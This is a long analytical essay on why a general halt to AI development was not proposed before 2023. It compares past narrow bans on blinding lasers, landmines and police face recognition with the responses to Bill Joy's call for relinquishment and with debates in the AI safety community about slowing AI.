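Amazon's pause has lasted much longer than the year it announced, but it is narrow. Under the *AWS Service Terms*, it applies only when police departments compare faces in criminal investigations, and searches for missing people are exempt. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the project involved face recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. A former employee has also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to police in the UK, which the company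 denies.

Microsoft's licence terms still forbid any use of its face recognition by or for an American police department. Microsoft described the pause as temporary, but it has lasted more than six years because Congress has not passed the national law that would end it.

These pauses are weak evidence that companies will accept restraint when it is expensive. They do suggest that a company can keep a promise for years when doing so costs little, but may look for loopholes when a large contract is at stake.

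### When crime rose

New Orleans banned police face recognition in December 2020. In the two years to spring 2022, the city had 67 per cent more homicide reports than in the previous two years, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the city council to repeal the ban. On 21 July the council voted 4 to 2 to let detectives resume using the software, which the mayor called a "force multiplying tool". The ordinance listed 39 crimes for which they could use it, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

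The council had no evidence that the ban had made anybody less safe. Murders in the city had already risen sharply during 2020, before the ban. In a three-hour debate covered by WWL-TV, Councilmember Lesli Harris complained that the police kept calling the software a silver bullet but had brought no data to show that it worked. The ACLU of Louisiana said afterwards that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had both admitted this. Most of the council voted for the ordinance anyway. Councillors who supported the ban in 2020 could point to people the software might harm, but two years later opponents of the ban could point to murder victims and suggest, without having to prove it, that the software would have helped catch the killers.

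Companies that sold the technology also pushed for repeal. Reuters reported that developers were lobbying more, and the Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, welcomed the New Orleans vote in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). This fits Wilson's scheme, in which groups that bear a concentrated cost resist. But murders rose at the same time as the lobbying, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying contributed to repeal.

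The new limits did not hold either. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, built a network of more than 200 cameras with face recognition and sent officers live alerts when someone on a watch list walked past. In *Project Dystopia*, EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, calls this a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance, which allowed searches only in specific investigations of violent crime. The council responded by considering whether to legalise live use.

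Virginia moved even faster. In 2021 its legislature barred local police from using face recognition without its specific authorisation, but from July 2022 a new law allowed them to use it. That law requires software that has scored at least 98 per cent in NIST's accuracy tests, so legislators had turned an objection to the technology into a standard for buying it. California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the end of 2022, and legislators did not renew it.

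Murders rose by almost 30 per cent across the United States in 2020. Rising crime made repeal more likely, but most of the cities with bans, including San Francisco, still had them at the end of 2022.

### When Russia became a threat again

The landmine treaty has faced a harder test, because its members could lose a war. Poland and Finland joined only in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely, and Finland then destroyed more than a million mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving, saying that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown greatly since their countries joined. Two weeks later Finland's government said it also intended to leave, and its parliament approved the withdrawal in June by 157 votes to 18.

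A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the UN. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Ukraine could not leave this way, because a state at war when the six months run out remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for that, and *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls the suspension unlawful. The clinic notes that all six governments cited national security.

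The five states that left the treaty all border Russia. Their estimate of the military value of mines had changed, though they had learned nothing new about what mines do to civilians. In the 1990s campaigners could argue that newer weapons did the same job, but in 2023 dense Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive, and Russia, which never signed the treaty, could lay as many mines as it liked.

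Norway does too, but it stayed in the treaty. It hosted the 1997 Oslo conference that adopted the treaty's text, and its government argued in 2025 that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. About 160 states remain members, so the withdrawals don't show that the norm has collapsed. But the states that left are among those most likely to need a minefield, and a ban isn't worth much if it holds only where nobody wants the weapon.

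### How opinion moves with military need

Public opinion seems to respond to the same pressure. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, found in a 2013 poll that 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. She asked people how they felt about such weapons and why, without giving them any particular reason to want them.

Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated a version of her question in an experiment he published in 2016. Some respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were no more effective. A comparison group read none of this. The participants were Americans who were easy to recruit, not a representative sample.

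In the comparison group, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Support was significantly higher among people who had read that the weapons were needed, and it was also higher if other countries or armed groups were developing them. Horowitz said in a later lecture, reported by The Colgate Maroon-News, that moral qualms went away once people heard that adversaries already had the technology.

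*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Carpenter, 2016) argued that the survey gave respondents only reasons to favour the weapons, and no scenarios in which the machines malfunctioned or killed civilians. A fair test would have included reasons to oppose them too. Carpenter also wrote that 50 per cent remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable descriptions. That is hard to reconcile with a starting figure of 48 per cent and a rise in support, unless she was describing only one version of the question.

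Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had left out a version with inferior weapons because Carpenter had already shown that people disliked them, and he wanted to know how firm that dislike was. He agreed that negative descriptions would probably increase opposition. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience, since opinion depended on context.

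Carpenter is right that the experiment gives people only one side of a real debate. But a government that wants the weapons would present that same side, probably with a particular enemy in mind. Support for a ban among people who haven't been told its drawbacks is a poor guide to what they will say in a crisis.

### What a general halt would have cost

Much less was at stake in the bans on lasers, mines and face recognition than in AI development as a whole, even before chatbots made AI famous. Canada published the first national AI strategy in March 2017. That July, China's State Council set out to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year, or about $150 billion at the time. In 2018, France promised €1.5 billion of public money and Germany €3 billion. President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership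 in AI in February 2019, and by the end of 2022 around 60 countries had a strategy. Many of these strategies had a chapter on ethics, but their purpose was to expand AI and speed up its development.

Private money was growing faster. According to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, private investment in AI was about $92 billion worldwide in 2022, some 18 times the figure for 2013, even after a fall of more than a quarter since 2021. About $47 billion went to American companies and $13 billion to Chinese ones. The United States had spent a little over $400 million on laser weapons before giving them up. In 2022 investors put that much into AI every few days, even allowing for inflation. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending, much of it on data centres for AI.

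Governments also saw AI as a contest. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, warned that China could overtake the United States. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research each year, to reach $32 billion in 2026, and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. An official who proposed a general halt in Washington that spring would have contradicted the commission's main message.

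Yet the same government was willing to slow AI development in China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI, and of the machines that make them. The policy had a concentrated cost. Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips, had warned that August that earlier restrictions could cost it $400 million of sales in a single quarter. A large industry's losses did not stop officials from considering and adopting restraint on AI when they expected it to give the country an advantage over its rival.

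### Undiscussable, or only unadoptable?

A general halt might have stayed off the agenda because it would have required such large sacrifices that nobody with power saw any point in proposing it. Or the sacrifices might only have ensured that a proposal would fail once somebody made it, in which case something else must explain why a halt was off the agenda before 2023.

Wilson's scheme fits the second possibility better. When a policy would burden a few people heavily and help many people a little, he expected a loud public fight, because legislators can gain a lot by drawing attention to it. Several burdensome bans got that kind of attention. States have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years, although the leading military powers want them. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the states that have them value more than any other weapon. The nuclear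 powers boycotted the negotiations and have not joined.

The nuclear treaty required little sacrifice from the states that wrote it, because they had no nuclear weapons to give up. By the same reasoning, governments with no leading AI company to protect should have found it easy to propose a general halt. Most governments were in that position between 2016 and 2022, when a few companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, built nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Many of these governments supported a ban on autonomous weapons that they would never have built, but none proposed a general halt. A halt would have deprived them of benefits they expected from AI developed elsewhere, but it is hard to believe that this alone kept all of them from proposing one.

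Proposals that required little sacrifice were not guaranteed attention either. Sweden's proposals on blinding lasers met with indifference in 1986, when hardly any army had such weapons. Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium on research that might create machines capable of suffering would have interrupted very few people's work, but no government took it up.

What people had to give up under a ban explains what happened after the ban reached an agenda better than it explains how the ban got there. The United States accepted the laser ban after its officers decided they could do without the weapon, New Orleans restored face recognition when murders rose, and Poland wanted mines again when it feared an invasion. But the prospect of giving something up may also have limited discussion indirectly, by discouraging the people best placed to start it. A ban on autonomous weapons had the support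 of AI researchers who had no wish to build them. By 2022 many of the researchers who worried most about advanced AI worked at the companies developing it, and a general halt would have stopped their own work.

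## Who asked for a general halt, and how were they answered?

Bill Joy's April 2000 essay was the best-known early call for a general halt. As a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, Joy had more to lose from a halt than most people. Other technologists replied within weeks, and a 2016 White House report repeated some of their objections. Several of these objections applied equally to a ban on autonomous weapons, which governments were discussing by 2016, so they can't by themselves explain why a general halt stayed off the agenda.

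### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he had always thought intelligent machines were very far away. He began to worry in 1998, after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. A physicist then told him that circuits made from single molecules were becoming practical. Joy now expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this might be enough to build a robot as intelligent as a person, and that robots able to copy themselves would soon follow.

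He grouped robotics with genetics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a molecule-sized machine or a robot might multiply until nobody could stop it. A laboratory accident could therefore do as much damage as an attack.

Joy also worried about who would have access to these technologies. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and secret information, and germ and chemical weapons had tended to need large programmes. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals or small groups could misuse them if they had the knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He considered alternatives such as settling other planets or building defences against runaway machines, but thought the defences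 would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat, and concluded that relinquishment was the only option left.

Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for any other country. The reasoning, as he described it, was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them may end up arming its enemies. This reasoning fits AI software well, since it is also expensive to develop and cheap to copy. But the precedent is mixed evidence that relinquishment works, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

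Joy admitted that verification would be hard. A ban is harder to verify the more the forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one, and companies were developing all three technologies for commercial reasons. Nuclear weapons had been easier to monitor because military work was fairly separate from civilian work and tests were easy to detect. Joy thought verification would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

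He did not say which robotics research should stop, who should stop it or when, so a government that agreed with the essay would still have had to work out what to prohibit. He proposed a discussion among experts. He had raised the subject at two events of the Aspen Institute, a forum for business and political leaders, and had suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957.

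The essay also made it easy for critics to associate Joy with Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Near the beginning, Joy quoted a long passage about people drifting into dependence on machines, then revealed that Kaczynski had written it. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. He also felt he had to insist that he was not a Luddite, a word that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.

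### Kurzweil's fine-grained alternative

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers, and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. They disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil rejected *broad* relinquishment, which would mean abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology. He supported *fine-grained* relinquishment, which is close to narrow restraint and means giving up a particular dangerous thing within a field while letting the rest continue.

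He objected that the broad kind would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, and that in a competitive economy it would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also argued that nanotechnology resulted from a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering, so there was no single project to cancel. A ban, he said, would push research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

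His examples of fine-grained relinquishment came from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, had proposed a guideline against building machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal would require replicating machines to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so that they could not multiply without its authorisation.

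These proposals are a good answer to Joy's point about self-replication, at least for nanotechnology, because engineers could follow them without giving up their field. Kurzweil admitted that the server could not work for living things, which carry their own genetic code. He offered no equivalent for intelligent machines. The closest he came was a comparison with computer viruses, whose harm he put at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. That comparison offers some reassurance about malicious software, but intelligent machines, unlike viruses, might outthink the people trying to stop them.

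Kurzweil's warning about underground research follows from Joy's own premise that individuals could do harm with knowledge alone. If so, a ban on open research won't stop a terrorist and may leave fewer people able to respond. The warning is weaker if the dangerous work requires a large facility, and the most capable AI systems have turned out to need enormous data centres.

The United States gave up biological weapons but continued microbiology research, which is an example of what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment. The decision supports his position better than Joy's, though Kurzweil did not discuss it.

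### Brown and Duguid on the missing brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy had left people out of his forecast. They recalled predictions from the 1950s that every house would have its own nuclear power plant. The forecasters had not allowed for the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that together drastically slowed the growth of nuclear power. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), added that experts in 1974 still expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were in fact about 100. Genetically modified food had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts and regulation hurt the companies selling it.

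In the longer reply, Brown and Duguid also argued that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings. They expected artificial replicators to be fragile at first and to need special conditions that people could control. They compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, who had argued two centuries earlier that population would outgrow the food supply. On Malthus's assumptions, population would have grown 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. They thought his mistake had helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor, and they feared that exaggerating new threats could make civil liberties seem expendable.

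This is a reasonable answer about nanomachines. It is less reassuring about software, because the surroundings a program needs are ordinary computers, which are everywhere. Brown and Duguid replied to that worry by pointing out that people can disconnect a computer or switch it off.

They had less to say about access by individuals. They argued that laboratories watch each other, which makes leaks less likely and easier to trace. But they conceded that a person who cuts himself off from such networks can be a significant threat, though hardly to society as a whole. Like Kurzweil, they did not discuss the biological-weapons decision.

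They answered that the worry about robots was premature. Computer science, they wrote, was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning ability and common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and the collective rating was zero. This was a fair description of the robots of 2000 but a poor forecast of AI, since computers now hold fluent conversations and write much of the world's software. Unlike the argument about social brakes, this answer worked only as long as AI stayed weak.

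The argument about social brakes is awkward to use against Joy because those brakes depend on people demanding restraint, as he did. Nuclear power slowed down because people demanded restraint, and nobody would have demanded it if everybody had trusted society to provide it. Brown and Duguid accepted this, describing alarmists as prophets whose warnings help to prevent what they predict. They also called for "radically new institutions" to manage the new technologies, but AI had no such institution in 2001, and they didn't describe one.

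### Enforcement and foresight

The philosopher Max More gave a blunter reply in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and asked how anyone could then stop every company, government and hidden group from working on the new technologies. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought enforcing it would be worse. He overstated the failure, since only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but he was right that an appeal to conscience would not bind people who disagreed with it.

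Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that people are bad at judging technologies. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him asking whether cars have been good or bad for society. If nobody can settle that with decades of hindsight, he argued, nobody can decide in advance which technologies to give up. This argument is strong against giving up a whole field with thousands of uses, but much weaker against banning something with one known effect, such as a laser designed to blind, because people can judge that effect without predicting the future of optics.

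### A survey finds relinquishment unworkable

Joy was not quite alone, as several writers had suggested outlawing AGI by 2013, when Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy first circulated a survey of ideas for dealing with it. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. The journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), cited about 300 works and sorted the proposals into actions by society, outside controls on an AGI, and ways of designing an AGI to be safe. The actions by society ranged from doing nothing to regulating research, and the last on the list was relinquishment, which took up about one of the paper's 33 pages.

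Some of the proposals on that page would have outlawed AGI itself. One group of researchers considered banning it, either permanently or until society had worked out how to reconcile human values with those of robots. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, whose main subject was genetic engineering, wanted AGI research to stop. He argued that societies had given up technologies before, citing examples such as Japan's abandonment of firearms in the 1600s and the Western bans on the pesticide DDT and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that Japan later fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably would not.

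Other proposals targeted computer hardware. Anthony Berglas suggested making new processors less powerful and destroying existing ones, though he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought this could work. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in computing depends on a small number of very expensive chip factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret. Regulating these factories was more practical than anything in Joy's essay, and the American export controls of 2022 relied on the same bottleneck.

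Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that proposals to relinquish AGI were not viable. They knew of no case in which people had given up a general technology with many uses "for good", and saw no theoretical reason to expect it. Relinquishment also had the same problems as regulation, but worse. Research might move to other countries, and a state that expected AGI to bring a huge military or economic advantage would be tempted to cheat. Several writers believed that a small group could develop AGI unnoticed, unlike nuclear weapons, which need a large infrastructure that inspectors can find. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that advanced research tends to need large investments, which might make it detectable.

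The verdict fits a permanent ban better than a pause, because the lack of a precedent for giving up a technology for good is only weak evidence against a temporary halt. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment but left room for a temporary halt, which their survey covered under regulation. Grant Wilson had proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate dangerous research, or even prohibit it temporarily, once a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern". Sotala and Yampolskiy called this possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI so far, and they generally supported regulation because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst outcomes.

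They did not expect governments to act soon, because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whose work they cited, thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to the public and policymakers.

### The Luddite Award

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to the "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse, among them Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that society should speed up AI development rather than spread fear about it.

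Musk and Hawking had asked for more research on AI in general, not a halt to it. If they could win this award for expressing alarm, anyone who asked laboratories to stop could expect harsher ridicule. But the award was a publicity exercise, and it's hard to say whether the prospect of ridicule changed what anybody proposed. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons were also nominated, and the treaty talks in Geneva continued anyway.

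### Stanford says AI is not one thing

In September 2016 a panel at Stanford University published the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project to assess the field every few years. The panel's 17 members included prominent AI researchers, and although it was not a public body, the White House cited its work a month later. The panel held that attempts to regulate AI "in general would be misguided". It reasoned that AI has no clear definition and isn't a single thing, so the risks differ from one use to another. A self-driving car and a program that reads X-rays can fail in different ways, and different agencies already oversee cars and medicine.

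AI100's *Defining AI* took a broad view of AI, placing human brains, Go-playing programs, thermostats and pocket calculators on one spectrum of intelligence, where they differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. The boundary of what people call AI moves, because they tend to stop using the term for a technique once it becomes familiar. The panel thought the lack of a precise definition had probably helped the field grow, since researchers could get on with their work.

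AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* warned that scaremongering could turn the public against technologies that might benefit everyone, which the panel said would be "a tragic mistake". It also warned that strict rules might stifle innovation or drive it abroad. The panel's evidence was a study of privacy law, which found that companies in Spain and France, where the rules were detailed, concentrated on avoiding fines. Companies in Germany and the United States, where the law set vaguer goals but had tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, took more responsibility for privacy themselves. The panel was considering how to regulate products. It wasn't trying to answer whether to stop developing a technology, and the study doesn't bear on that question.

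One panel member, Oren Etzioni, had signed the July 2015 letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. That was consistent with opposing a law about AI in general, because someone who thinks each use of AI needs its own rules can still want to prohibit one use.

### The White House says the fear should change little

The Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, after five public workshops and a consultation that drew 161 responses. The report discussed whether superintelligent machines might escape human control and even cause human extinction, but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

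Part of the reason was timing. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away. A covering letter said machines were very unlikely to match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years (by 2036). The council noted that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries, and that early forecasts about AI had often been much too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

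The council also argued, without relying on a date, that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said that working on present problems of security, privacy and safety was the best way to prepare for later, more extreme ones, and that the government should also invest in research on long-term risks.

That argument holds only if a halt is not among the policies under consideration. Better security and more safety research are worth having whether or not the fears are justified, but stopping work on the most capable systems makes sense only if those systems might cause a catastrophe. The council discussed that danger on the record, which almost no other public body had done, but it did not treat a halt as an option it needed to reject.

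The same report also contains the much-quoted statement that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". This statement describes the general consensus of the people who answered the consultation, though the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank that had made a submission, welcomed it as the administration's view. According to *Smart Regulations* (2016), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, most respondents thought that existing rules were sufficient if agencies adapted them where necessary. The administration itself took much the same approach, for example by starting from existing safety rules for cars and aircraft.

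MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects some of the responses. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, wrote that nobody should curtail AI research "because of false perceptions of threat and potential dystopian futures". Yet in the same submission it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs".

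Nobody in MIRI's selection asked for a halt. The respondents who took superintelligence most seriously, including Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and MIRI itself, wanted research on making it safe. Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing was the most sceptical about building AGI at all, and wrote that it had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". But he asked only for long-term discussion of the ethics and did not want anyone to impede narrower kinds of AI.

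President Obama told Wired that general AI was still a reasonably long way off. If it drew near in three or five decades, he thought, a later generation would see it coming and work out what to do. That assumed people would recognise the signs, but researchers gave different answers when officials asked them what the signs would be. Some said a single system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, such as all of a household's cleaning. Others expected separate methods to merge into one, or looked for solutions to particular technical problems, such as applying what a system has learned in one task to another.

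### Which objections also applied to autonomous weapons?

Critics of a general halt argued that nobody could define what to stop, that the harm was too distant, that nobody could enforce a halt, and that the benefits of AI were too large. Governments also heard the first three arguments about autonomous weapons, but they kept discussing those weapons.

Delegates in Geneva began their talks without an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. AI in general is harder to define, as the Stanford panel's examples of thermostats and calculators suggest, but a halt need not cover everything called AI. The White House described AGI in one sentence. The main difficulty was saying which current research would lead to it. Goertzel and Pitt argued that there is no clear line between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to draw one had failed. Advocates of a halt later addressed this difficulty with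 limits on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. No such measure was in general use in 2016, so a law would have been hard to draft, though a committee could still have met to discuss one.

The harm from human-level AI seemed about as distant in 2016 as the harm from fully autonomous weapons had in 2012. The White House report cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, 24 years later. The report considered such predictions highly uncertain, but so were predictions about autonomous weapons. It also noted that the United States was active in international talks on these "potential weapon systems" and that officials were drafting a government-wide policy on them. The difference was the legal duty to review unfinished weapons, which had no counterpart for AI research.

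Enforcement was a serious problem for both a ban on autonomous weapons and a halt to advanced AI. An inspector can't easily tell by looking at a drone whether it chooses its own targets, and an army could add or remove that ability with new software. A halt might be easier to monitor in some respects, if Branwen was right about chip factories. States also adopt bans without good enforcement, as they did with the protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors. But fewer violations would be enough to make a halt fail. A weapons ban that most states obey still prevents some deaths, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that a single country's refusal to restrict AGI could lead to catastrophe. Enforcement is therefore a stronger objection to relying on a halt than to discussing one.

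Only the objection about benefits applied mainly to a halt on AI as a whole. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave civilian robotics alone, and the benefits lost would be ones that go to armies. The White House report, for example, credited autonomy with making some military operations safer and more humane. Joy could not promise a cancer patient who was waiting for a treatment from one of the fields he wanted to restrict that it would still arrive. Even if a halt covered only AGI, nobody could say how many of AI's expected benefits depended on the research that would have to stop.

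## Why did most people who feared advanced AI not ask for a halt?

Many of the critics who answered Bill Joy thought his fears exaggerated or premature. But by 2022 an AI safety community of researchers and funders thought advanced AI might kill everyone, and most of them did not ask for a halt either. The signatories of the January 2015 letter had asked for research, and most of the worried people who came after them did the same. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, gives the fullest account of their reasons. Grace had spent months raising the idea of slowing down AI with people she knew, and she recorded why they rejected it.

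Grace was arguing against the reasons as she listed them, so she is not a neutral witness. She also warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that people in Washington, or elsewhere in Berkeley, might be having different conversations. By her account, the people around her were happy to avoid speeding AI up, and some were planning for developers to slow down together later, but she rarely met anyone working out how to slow AI down now.

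Others in the community remember something similar. A year after writing *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, its author recalled that most people had thought a slowdown impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and many poor ones. In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2021 admits that fear of alienating OpenAI led them to downvote one of the few articles that questioned the community's deference to AI companies. In April 2022, *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, by the pseudonymous lc (2022), urged people to persuade researchers at the leading companies to stop. Some readers told lc that the subject was practically taboo, while others said they had been discussing it for years. Both may have been right, since people can discuss an idea privately for years without proposing it in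 public.

### The case against asking

The best-known case against a slowdown was Scott Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in August 2022. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as a single "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. He thought AI already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. People worried about AI had helped found both companies, and former OpenAI safety researchers had founded Anthropic. Anthropic had just raised $580 million, mostly from investors who believed in its promise of safety.

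Alexander's main argument was that a campaign to shame AI developers would mostly slow the ones capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would then take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. American regulation could bind both companies but not China, so he added a third option, superintelligence from China in 2048. He made up these dates, and he admitted that the answer might change if the delay were 30 years instead of four, because safety researchers could learn so much in that time.

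He also thought the community would lose useful allies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Safety research recruited from students and academics, who generally liked AI research and might come to see the safety community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to slow down when it mattered most. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had said that as superintelligence got closer, the best thing might be to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail.

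Alexander was not against a halt in principle. He considered a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives hostile to technology. He was even willing to accept a law allowing only three big companies to research AGI, very slowly, though he disliked the idea. But when he asked people who worked on AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

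Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, was more pessimistic about politics. He expected any attempt to slow AGI research through regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought it would backfire by making AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". He had some reason to expect the Luddite label, since the Luddite Award of 2016 had gone to people who asked for much less than a halt.

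Eliezer Yudkowsky was more afraid of AI than almost anyone, but he thought that stopping the leading companies would achieve little. In 2022 he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The necessary processors were everywhere and the methods kept improving, so restraint by the leaders would only delay the disaster. Preventing it would require progress in both hardware and software to stop completely and worldwide. This is an argument against a partial halt, and it extends to asking for a complete one only if one assumes that a complete halt is unattainable.

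Grace also noticed motives that people were less ready to defend. Some hoped that advanced AI would cure ageing within their lifetimes, so even a short delay might mean they died before the cure came. Others disliked siding with the Luddites, wanted to help work out how to build a mind, or felt uncomfortable obstructing somebody else's project. She suspected that some people dropped the subject because the words "slow down AI" made them think of sabotage or terrorism. She couldn't show how common any of these motives were. Kurzweil had also objected to Joy that a halt would deprive people of the technology's benefits, but some of those who now shared this worry thought the technology might kill them.

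### Grace's replies

Grace mainly complained that her colleagues applied a double standard. They had spent some 15 years trying to make a superintelligent machine safe, but they dismissed persuading companies and governments to wait as hopelessly ambitious. Alexander had earlier told policy researchers that an agreement with China sounded really hard. They asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

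She thought people exaggerated how much coordination a slowdown would need. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because eating it is in nobody's interest. If building advanced AI would probably kill the builder too, spreading accurate information about the danger might bring about much of the slowdown. She added that societies have often slowed valuable technologies out of caution.

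The comparison with sand is weak, because nobody benefits from eating a little sand, whereas each slightly better AI system had so far been useful and had not killed everyone. One of her readers pointed out that nobody knows which improvement will be the fatal one. Developers could all agree that AI becomes fatal at some point and still each decide that their next model falls short of it. Even if 99 laboratories thought the next step too dangerous, one that disagreed could still take it.

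Some people worried about offending AI companies and described a campaign for slower progress as "defecting" against friends. Grace objected that this made caution sound dishonourable. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which suggests that many of them might welcome more caution. She argued that even if a campaign by the safety community would be a betrayal, people outside it could ask for a slowdown without betraying anyone. Similarly, if only fear of China stopped the United States from slowing down, China was in an excellent position to propose that both do so.

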